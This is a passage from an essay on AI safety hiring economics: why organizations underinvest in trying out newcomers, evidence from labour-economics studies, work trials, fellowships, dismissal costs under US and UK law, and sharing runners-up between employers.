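The field gains $50,000 on average in every case, but the organization gains only if it can keep a successful researcher for more than three years and four months after the trial. If it expects to lose her sooner, it is better off leaving the post empty or hiring someone another organization has already tried. When every organization reasons this way, too few newcomers get a first year.

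Some newcomers address the problem by doing trial work unpaid, though few people with a family to support could do this for long. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described treating her paid work as a web designer like a side project for six months while she volunteered to redesign one organization's events page and another's whole website. By the end she had promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

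Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested the theory by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and posting a public evaluation of each, detailed for some and coarse for others. Both being hired and receiving a more detailed evaluation substantially improved workers' later employment. Because the selection was random, the hired workers can't have done better simply because she had picked the best ones. Other employers had apparently been passing over people they were willing to hire once somebody else had tried them.

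The workers Pallais hired might merely have taken jobs from others, so she also looked at the market as a whole. She concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits exceeded its cost. Her result shows a gap between private and shared benefits, but trying someone out on an online task is much cheaper than supervising their research for a year. AI safety employers also tend to share their opinions of former staff privately, so fewer people learn from each trial.

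### Why employers keep bidding for people they know

*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models an industry in which nobody knows how talented a newcomer is until that person does the job, and then every employer knows. Workers can't commit to staying with the employer who discovered them, and they can't afford to pay for their own trials. Employers therefore bid too much for people with a track record and try too few newcomers. The industry ends up with many "mediocre" workers, who are better than the average newcomer but not good enough to justify keeping newcomers out.

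Suppose, to simplify, that newcomers' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 100, one year in the job reveals it, and a career lasts ten years. An employer choosing between a newcomer, whose ability will be 50 on average, and a veteran whose ability is known to be 60 will pick the veteran. The employer gains little from the chance that the newcomer's ability is 95, because rivals would then bid her pay up to what she is worth.

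If employers keep every veteran with ability above 50, average ability in the industry settles at about 70. If they kept only veterans above 76 and filled the other posts with newcomers, the average would rise to 76, even though newcomers would then fill about a third of the posts instead of a fifth. No single employer has a reason to make that change, because it would bear the losses from newcomers who failed but share the benefit of those who succeeded with other employers.

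Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked for this pattern in four decades of football coaches' results. More than a fifth of the time that a club hired an experienced coach, the coach was worse than the average recent newcomer. About 40% of these hires fell below the threshold that would maximize the profession's long-run average ability. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*, Peeters explains that clubs want certainty, so a club in danger of relegation will settle for a below-average coach whose record it knows. A small safety organization that can't risk a failed hire is in a similar position.

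The loss was small, however. Peeters and colleagues estimated that replacing the mediocre hires with newcomers would raise average ability by 0.1 standard deviations, about enough to move a coach from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The loss could be larger in research if the best researchers are many times better than average, or smaller because it takes longer to find out how good a new researcher is.

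The answer also depends on how much of the scarcity of talent comes from a failure to discover it, a question the economist Autor (2026) raises in *Superstars & Mediocrities*. More trials would help a great deal if many people who could do good safety research have never had the chance, but they would mainly produce more failures if very few people could ever do it.

### Shared goals and richer rivals

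A nonprofit that fully valued the safety work its former staff do elsewhere would go by the last column of the table and hire the newcomer. A donor who funds several organizations benefits wherever the newcomer ends up, and could cover the first employer's loss. But a nonprofit also has to show its donors what it did with their money, and if they judge it by its own output, a newcomer who leaves after a year won't help much.

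Large AI companies can outbid small groups for proven staff, and people in AI safety disagree about whether this is a benefit or a loss. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, estimated in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that 22% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety at for-profit companies and about 2% were working to make AI more capable at the leading developers. He regards the safety work at these companies as valuable on the whole.

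Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, replied that working at these companies had pressured many people into understating the danger from AI. If he is right, some of the gains to later employers in the table should be zero or negative, and a small group that trains its best researcher and then loses her to a large company has left everyone worse off.

A group might try to protect itself by hiring people before rivals notice them. Vohra (2025), in *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, argues that the threat of poaching leads employers to hire early, when they know little about a candidate. Hiring early makes them less likely to get someone very good, but rivals also learn less about the person. Early hiring disappears if everyone can see clearly how good each employer's staff are, but people still end up in the wrong jobs because of the incentives of lower-ranked employers.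 Vohra's model isn't about AI safety, where published work makes it hard for a small group to hide a good researcher for long.

### People who stop looking

The 2026 interviews with candidates and employers suggest whom the field may be losing. Seven of the 18 candidates no longer felt they could sustainably put more into their search. Five had started building something of their own, and three more were considering it. People who had been through career transition programs said that others in their cohorts had given up on AI safety, including some with long experience in technology and financial operations.

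Karen Maria Alston, who is trying to move into the field, described the same pattern in a comment on Marais's post. She had watched skilled people spend months studying, networking and volunteering, then leave for other sectors. One of her career mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income. Alston wondered whether the field was selecting people who could endure a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most.

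Unsuccessful applications also take a lot of time, nearly all of it the applicants'. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people apply and spend four hours on each application, the 499 who don't get the job lose 1,996 hours. Even if nine in ten applications were machine-written and took no real effort, the rest would take about 200 hours. An employer doesn't pay for this time, so it has little reason to keep its process short. It also has little reason to explain a rejection, since a candidate who learns from the explanation will probably use it at another organization. Seven interviewees named the lack of useful feedback as something the field could improve.

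Someone leaving is a loss to the field only if they would have added something that the people who fill the available jobs don't. The interviews can't show this, because nobody followed the people who left or compared them with those who were hired. Another commenter on the same post, Cathy Bogaart, had over 20 years' experience in communications and was looking for a role herself. She suggested that there might be no shortage, and said she would be content if employers were hiring the most capable people. Someone else pointed out that generalists wouldn't need months of unpaid work to get a job if demand for them were really huge.

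Referrals give a stronger reason to think that employers miss good outsiders. Ben West, a hiring manager who also replied to Marais, found it hard to write an advertisement that would attract only highly skilled generalists. One solution was to ask people he knew well for recommendations, but he acknowledged that this meant he didn't hire from outside his circle. Mark Aiken answered that if everyone did this, the same people would play "musical chairs" among the same organizations.

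Relying on referrals can make sense for each employer, but a candidate usually earns a recommendation by working for someone in the field. An employer that hires only recommended candidates benefits from trials that other organizations paid for and never gives anyone a first trial itself.

### When a mis-hire harms other organizations

Cautious hiring also benefits people outside the organization. If an evaluator carelessly reports that a model can't help with a dangerous task, other researchers may build on the result, and a regulator may rely on it. The evaluator's employer bears only part of the harm. Weak work by one group can also lower outsiders' opinion of the whole field.

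In an ordinary market, customers eventually abandon a company whose product doesn't work. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that safety nonprofits lack this check because they are guided mainly by funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area. If so, a group could do mistaken or useless work for years without finding out.

Another commenter, Cleo, thought AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors can back many risky companies because they can't lose more than they put in, but a safety organization, in Cleo's view, can do unlimited harm. Kidd replied that a small organization would find it hard to make matters much worse, because the economy already puts so much effort into making AI more capable. His exceptions included a new frontier AI company and a "toxic" advocacy group.

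Recruits can also work against the aims of those who trained them. A commenter who had helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the participant their efforts had most clearly affected arrived uninterested in AI safety, left wanting to work on it, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. A cautious employer would hardly prevent such cases by rejecting weak candidates, since skilled people can do the most to advance AI capabilities.

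### Have funders held back growth?

An organization has another reason to avoid unproven staff if it doubts that its funders will let it grow. Kidd claims that grantmakers have slowed the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepts that this can be right in particular cases, but thinks it discourages people from starting ambitious projects. He also blames an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement because one would dilute the field's quality. He notes that the leading AI companies went on to double or triple in size each year without apparent concern about dilution.

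Kidd doesn't name a funder or a grant. He says that his claims have less support than he would like, and that he has a conflict of interest because he runs an organization of the kind he wants funded. Open Philanthropy's movement-building team more than tripled its annual grants between 2019 and 2021, which seems to be evidence against his claims, but a funder can spend more in total and still hold back particular groups.

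Kidd reports that applications to MATS were rising 1.8-fold a year from prospective fellows and 2.2-fold from mentors, while the number of working researchers was rising only 1.25-fold. At that rate, the number of researchers would grow about sixfold in eight years. Kidd considers what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger and concludes that training programs and founders are the main constraints. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organizations. These would add jobs, which existing employers can't do just by lowering their hiring bars.

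Kidd says he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution, because funders and advanced programs can filter out weak applicants. Habryka replied that people who feel unfairly excluded may turn against the selection process, and that some will work hard to get in anyway, making it harder for every employer and funder to tell who is good. He compared this to a market for "lemons", in which buyers can't tell sound used cars from bad ones and so distrust them all. Another commenter added that filtering takes skilled people's time and that more good candidates get overlooked in a larger pool. If they are right, a program that attracts more applicants makes selection harder for the whole field.

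The argument then turned to whether MATS's own participants had improved. Kidd reported that the program's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that participants' coding scores and their ratings from mentors had gone up. Habryka thought the typical participant had become worse, and said he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were gaming the process. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth rounds guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had also included more very incompetent people. Kidd and Habryka disagreed partly because Kidd was judging technical skill, while Habryka cared more about whether people understood why AI might be dangerous.

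Neel, a MATS mentor, raised a different objection: people should generally gain experience in the field before starting an organization, because founders have nobody to defer to and may never get clear evidence that they were wrong. He struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that Neel had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. This is a good example of a gamble on an unproven person that benefited many other organizations, but Kidd chose it knowing how it had turned out.

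### Which shared cost is larger?

In the example of the untried researcher, the field gains $50,000 on average from the trial, which fails 70% of the time. The gain disappears if the average failure costs other organizations more than about $71,000. That equals 114 hours of senior staff time at $625 an hour, or a one-in-14 chance of $1 million in damage.

A failed hire in a junior research or operations post probably does less harm than that to other organizations. A supervisor normally sees the person's work before anyone else relies on it, and most of the wasted time is the employer's, which the $100,000 already includes. For these posts, the field probably loses more from trying too few newcomers than from the harm bad hires do to other organizations. The opposite may be true of founders, grantmakers and evaluators who work alone, because other people act on their judgment and may not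 discover a mistake for years.

This conclusion is tentative even for junior posts, because nobody has measured how many good people the field loses or how much harm failed hires do to other organizations. It also depends heavily on how many newcomers would succeed. If 20% would succeed instead of 30%, the field's gains from the trial would only equal its losses, before counting any harm to other organizations.

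## What makes a wrong hire less costly?

An employer who is unsure about a newcomer can find out more before making an offer, let a bad hire go sooner, or organize supervision and access so that a weak hire does less harm.

| Remedy | Cost it lowers | Who pays | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work trial | Chance of a mis-hire | The employer, and candidates who don't get the job | Employers' own accounts |
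| Fellowship | Chance of a mis-hire, and early training | The host or its donors, and fellows on low stipends | Hiring figures without a comparison group |
| Structured mentor evaluation | Chance of a mis-hire | Mentors, in time | None yet |
| Fixed term or probation with clear early goals | Time that a mis-hire stays | The new hire, who has less security | Employers' own accounts |
| Severance pay | Managers' reluctance to dismiss | The employer | None yet |
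| Research manager | Mentoring time | The employer or a training program | No measured effect |
| Staged access to secrets | Harm from leaks | Colleagues, who can share less | Expert advice and one near miss |
| Shared list of runners-up | Search time and vacancies | Whoever keeps the list | None yet |

### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

The best-documented long trial in this community took place in 2018, when Open Philanthropy was recruiting research analysts. According to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid work tests and an interview. Twelve of them then worked in person for three months. Nearly all of them evaluated the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program, and each did at least one more project in their own specialty.

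Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12 trialists, and hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were so good. It paid trialists a salary, provided health insurance and help with moving, and offered three months' severance to anyone it didn't hire. If all 12 stayed to the end and the other eight took the severance, it paid 60 months of salary, or 15 months for each of the four hires. Open Philanthropy called the recruitment a full-year effort.

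Open Philanthropy usually needed two months to judge a trialist. Muehlhauser doubted it could shorten this to less than four to six weeks, because much of the work was new and there were no finished examples to show trialists. Trialists didn't always know how they would be evaluated, and they found the program more stressful than its organizers had realized. Open Philanthropy decided not to run another trial on that scale in the near future, and planned instead to try out fewer people and tailor the work to each.

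The account describes what a long trial involves, but not whether it led to better hires than the work tests would have. Muehlhauser wrote too soon to know how the four turned out. He also suspected that several of the candidates Open Philanthropy couldn't take on would do excellent work there in the future.

### How long a trial has to be

Some of the organizations that spoke to MATS Research in 2025 found three months too short for people to show independence. Others proposed four-week trials only for hiring, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. A four-week trial is a third as long, so the shorter length alone would only triple the number of people screened. The rest of the gain presumably comes from not expecting participants to finish projects.

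Suppose a program can try out either ten people for three months or 45 people for four weeks, and one in five would succeed if hired. Suppose also that the long trial passes 90% of those who would succeed and 10% of the others, while the short trial passes 70% and 25%. Two or three people will pass the long trial, each with a 69% chance of succeeding if hired. About 15 will pass the short trial, each with a 41% chance. The short trial finds three times as many people who would succeed, but it helps only if an employer is willing to hire someone with a 41% chance of success.

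Many employers use trials much shorter than four weeks. The *Analyst* advertisement from Palisade Research, a small group that demonstrates how people could misuse AI, describes a paid trial of one to two weeks. METR used to end its hiring process with a trial of a few weeks, but its *Careers* page now gives a typical length of about two days. Two days is enough to see how someone takes feedback or works through a problem with colleagues, but hardly enough to see whether they choose good problems.

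The Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit then hiring for its Berlin office, ran a one-week trial for four finalists. Each did several real tasks and met every staff member. Two received offers, and a third received an extended trial. The organizers found the week very useful, although they had left some tasks too vague, especially for the finalist who took part remotely. The whole hiring round, with 66 applicants, took about 400 staff hours.

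### Who can't take part in a trial

The foundation considered letting future candidates choose between a one-week and a four-week trial. A reader objected that few employers would give four weeks off to try out for another job, so most candidates would have to resign for what had been a 50% chance of an offer. Those who could manage only a week would have less time to prove themselves. At Open Philanthropy the chance of an offer was one in three, though the severance gave unsuccessful trialists three more months to find work.

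Muehlhauser reports that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which he thought might mean the demanding process had lost fewer good people than he had feared. But a parent with a secure job who hears about a three-month trial may never apply, and so wouldn't be counted as withdrawing. Such people are often the experienced outsiders that small organizations say they lack.

Immigration rules exclude others from paid trials. Someone whose visa ties them to one employer generally can't take paid work from another, even for two days. METR pays for its trials "subject to visa and other restrictions." About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its work tests, said they would need a visa to work in the United States.

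A small paid project that can be done in the evenings would suit more people. METR's operations lead once used a list of interested people at another organization to find someone for a small project. It went well, and that person later became a leader at a prominent effective altruism organization. This is a single example, remembered because it succeeded, but such a project costs an employer little if it fails.

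### Fellowships as a long look

A fellowship gives an employer months to watch someone work, and the employer doesn't have to dismiss anyone when it ends. The clearest figures on how many fellows their hosts hire come from a large company, Anthropic. More than 200 people have joined its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of the fellows in past cohorts went on to work there full-time. Anthropic says in a job advertisement for the program that over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer, but that it doesn't guarantee one.

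Anthropic hires over a third of the fellows it observes, so it seems to find the observation useful. The figures don't show whether those hires do better than people Anthropic recruits directly. A ten-person group also can't copy a program that gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month.

Small groups mostly rely on fellowships that others run. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine programs. He estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, but warned that he had judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He was more confident that 11% had gone on to do another fellowship, which he thought inefficient. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of support instead of three.

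Fellows can also stay in the field without being hired by a small organization. When MATS followed up with participants in an extension of one of its 2024 programs, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations. A third were doing independent research, and 17% had no job. Conditions may have changed since, but few of these fellowships had led directly to a job at a small AI safety organization.

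A group that hires someone else's fellow mainly gains the mentor's opinion. In a 2025 survey answered by 123 MATS alumni, 21 said a mentor's reference had helped them, compared with 32 who named better research skills and 30 who named a stronger résumé. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

The employers in the MATS interviews found ordinary academic references of little use because, they said, professors describe all their students as brilliant. They suggested that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation of qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Writing one might take a mentor an hour or two, and every later employer could use it.

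Such an evaluation helps employers only if they know how generously the mentor rates people. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, so most mentors rate one or two people at a time, and it would take years to learn which of them rate too generously. Mentors also want their fellows to find jobs, which may inflate their ratings. Fellowships could test the evaluations with little effort by asking employers, a year after each hire, whether the mentor's rating was right.

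### Parting sooner

A trial before the offer and a quick dismissal after it partly substitute for each other. Suppose a finalist for the junior research post has a 50% chance of success, and a good hire gains the group $272,000. As in the earlier example, a weak hire costs the group $361,000 if he stays a year and $116,000 if he leaves at three months. A four-week trial as accurate as the one above costs about $28,000, which covers a month's pay and eight hours a week of a mentor's time.

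| | Weak hires stay a year | Weak hires leave at three months |
|---|---|---|
| Make an offer at once | −$45,000 | +$78,000 |
| Run a four-week trial first | +$22,000 | +$52,000 |

The trial is well worth running for a group that is slow to dismiss people. A group that always decides within three months whether to keep a new hire does better without it, because the first three months of the job serve as the trial and the group doesn't lose suitable people to a wrong trial result. This comparison leaves out harm that dismissal can't undo and harm to a person who gave up another job for this one.

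Few managers act that quickly, even when they know they should. Zabel was reluctant because of the unhappiness involved, a start-up founder worried about morale, and GiveWell felt an obligation to people who had moved or resigned to join it. Vague expectations make the delay worse. If nobody has said what a new hire should produce in the first three months, the manager can't tell a bad match from a slow start or poor instructions, and it always seems fair to give the person another month.

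Agreeing on goals in the first week makes it easier to judge whether a new hire is working out. For a research engineer, the goals might be to reproduce a published result by week four with no more than two hours of help a week, and to run a new experiment by week ten. Writing the goals takes a manager an afternoon. No study of small safety groups has tested whether this speeds up decisions, but Open Philanthropy's trial shows that confusion can result when goals aren't agreed.

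Severance eases the manager's sense of obligation to a weak hire. Once training is over, the weak hire in the example costs the group about $26,000 a month, of which $17,500 is mentors' time and the rest salary. Three months' severance would cost $25,000, so it pays for itself if it leads the manager to let the hire go one month earlier. Promising severance in the original offer may also attract people who couldn't otherwise risk leaving a secure job.

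A job on a fixed-term contract, such as one for six months, ends unless the manager renews it. On a permanent contract, a weak hire stays if the manager is indecisive. Fixed-term contracts give the new hire less job security, and the strongest candidates, who have permanent offers elsewhere, are the most likely to refuse them.

### How the law sets the price of a mistake

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, which means either side can end it at any time without giving a reason, unless they have agreed otherwise. An employer still can't dismiss someone for an illegal reason, such as their race or because they reported certain kinds of wrongdoing.

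In Great Britain, employees who have worked for an employer for two years can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal. The employer then needs a fair reason, such as inability to do the job, and a fair process, which for poor performance normally includes a warning and time to improve. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the qualifying period to six months from 1 January 2027, a date the government fixed in regulations on 26 May 2026, according to Browne Jacobson's *ERA 2025 further details on changes to unfair dismissal protections*.

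According to the UK government's *Factsheet*, employees who already have six months' service on that date gain protection immediately. A London group that hired a researcher in March 2026 and is still unsure about her therefore has until the end of December 2026 to dismiss her under the old rule, instead of until March 2028. Employees are already protected from discrimination and some kinds of dismissal from their first day, and that doesn't change. Northern Ireland has its own law.

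A group that uses the full six months and then dismisses the weak hire in the example would lose about $200,000, which justifies a hiring bar of 42%. BCLP's *Employment Rights Act 2025 key changes to unfair dismissal* advises employers to set an extendable probation of three to four months. This is longer than Open Philanthropy needed to judge most of its trialists, but people who look good only under close supervision might still pass.

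After six months, the employer can still dismiss someone, but if warnings and reviews take two months, they add about $52,000 to the cost of the weak hire. A tribunal award is usually much smaller. The median award for unfair dismissal in 2023/24 was £6,746, or roughly $9,000, though this excludes legal fees, staff time and settled cases.

The Act also removes the cap on compensation, which is now a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. The Department for Business and Trade's *Unfair dismissal changes* (2026) summarizes meetings at which participants worried that this would affect hiring, particularly for highly paid jobs. Tribunals will still base compensation on what the person has lost and is likely to lose, so a well-paid researcher who soon finds a similar job should have a modest claim.

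British groups can't avoid the new rule by hiring everyone on one-year contracts. Letting a fixed-term contract expire counts as a dismissal, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights* guidance, so from January the employer will need a fair reason once the person has worked for six months. A five-month contract would avoid this, but few people will move to London for five months' work. The right covers only employees, and Palisade advertised for full-time contractors, but a British tribunal considers how somebody actually works, not just what the contract calls them.

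Employment law probably explains only a small part of the caution in AI safety hiring. Open Philanthropy ran its trial in California, where it could have hired all 12 people and dismissed eight of them three months later at little legal risk. METR, in Berkeley, also uses trials. In an at-will state, the main advantage of a trial is that both sides expect it to end, so nobody has to treat the ending as a firing.

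### More supervision and less access

Groups that can't afford another senior researcher may be able to hire a research manager, who helps researchers plan projects, checks their progress and removes obstacles. Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that research managers don't need to be great researchers but are particularly hard to find. The employers in the MATS interviews also reported growing demand for people who support research and manage projects.

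Suppose a research manager whose time costs $100 an hour does half of the work that a weak hire creates for mentors, whose time is worth $625 an hour. The loss over a year falls from $361,000 to about $252,000, and the hiring bar falls from 57% to 48%. The manager can't take on much of the other half, because tasks such as finding errors in an experiment's design require a researcher's knowledge.

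A group with two juniors can't keep a full-time research manager busy, and a bad one would hurt both juniors. Training programs can spread the expense. MATS gives each fellow a dedicated research manager, paid for by the program's donors, but there seems to be no published comparison of how fellows do with and without one. Several small groups in the same office could also share a manager.

An organization can limit harm from leaks by widening a new hire's access in stages. An evaluator might start with published results and public models, receive outputs from unreleased models after passing probation, and see an AI company's internal plans only when a project requires it. Similar limits kept METR's most sensitive data out of reach when an attacker stole a researcher's access key.

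Staging helps more the faster the group recognizes a mis-hire. If access stays limited for six months, a mis-hire who leaves within that time never sees anything very sensitive, but for one who stays three years, the limit covers only a sixth of their time there. Staging also can't reveal an impostor who waits for full access, or a careful person who becomes careless later. And it delays the work, since an evaluator hired to test unreleased models can't test them until she gets access.

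### Passing on the runners-up

Employers usually discard what they learn about the applicants they don't hire. After its trial, Open Philanthropy had come to know eight people well but hadn't hired them, and more than a hundred of its applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its aims. It offered to introduce some of the strongest applicants to other employers, but when Muehlhauser wrote, it was too early to know how many had found jobs that way.

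Zurek suggests several ways to do this more regularly. A fellowship could tell applicants when they met its standard and were turned down only for lack of room, and other programs could let those applicants go straight to an interview. Organizations could exchange applications more often or keep a common database of promising people they had turned down. Many application forms already ask candidates for permission to share their details, and she thinks employers could use that permission more.

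A shared list mostly lowers the cost of searching. In the example, the hiring round for the junior researcher took 80 hours of senior time, worth $50,000. If another group's test results let the employer skip half of that, it would save $25,000 and perhaps fill the post two months sooner. The list may also bring in people who wouldn't have applied on their own. Muehlhauser judged that three of Open Philanthropy's five hires might not have applied without personal encouragement.

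The first employer has to write the notes but the second one benefits, so it would make more sense for a funder or a training program to keep the list than for any small group to do it. The notes would also need to describe the job and the test. A runner-up for a job evaluating grants may be the wrong person to run experiments, and a second employer that knows only that someone came close will have to test them again.

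Sharing opinions can also spread mistakes. If three groups rely on one manager's wrong judgment of a candidate, the candidate may lose three jobs instead of one. A list of only the people employers recommend does less harm than one that includes reasons for rejection. But in a field this small, some employers may still start to hold a person's absence from the list against them, even though most of the people missing from it will be ones no employer has tried.
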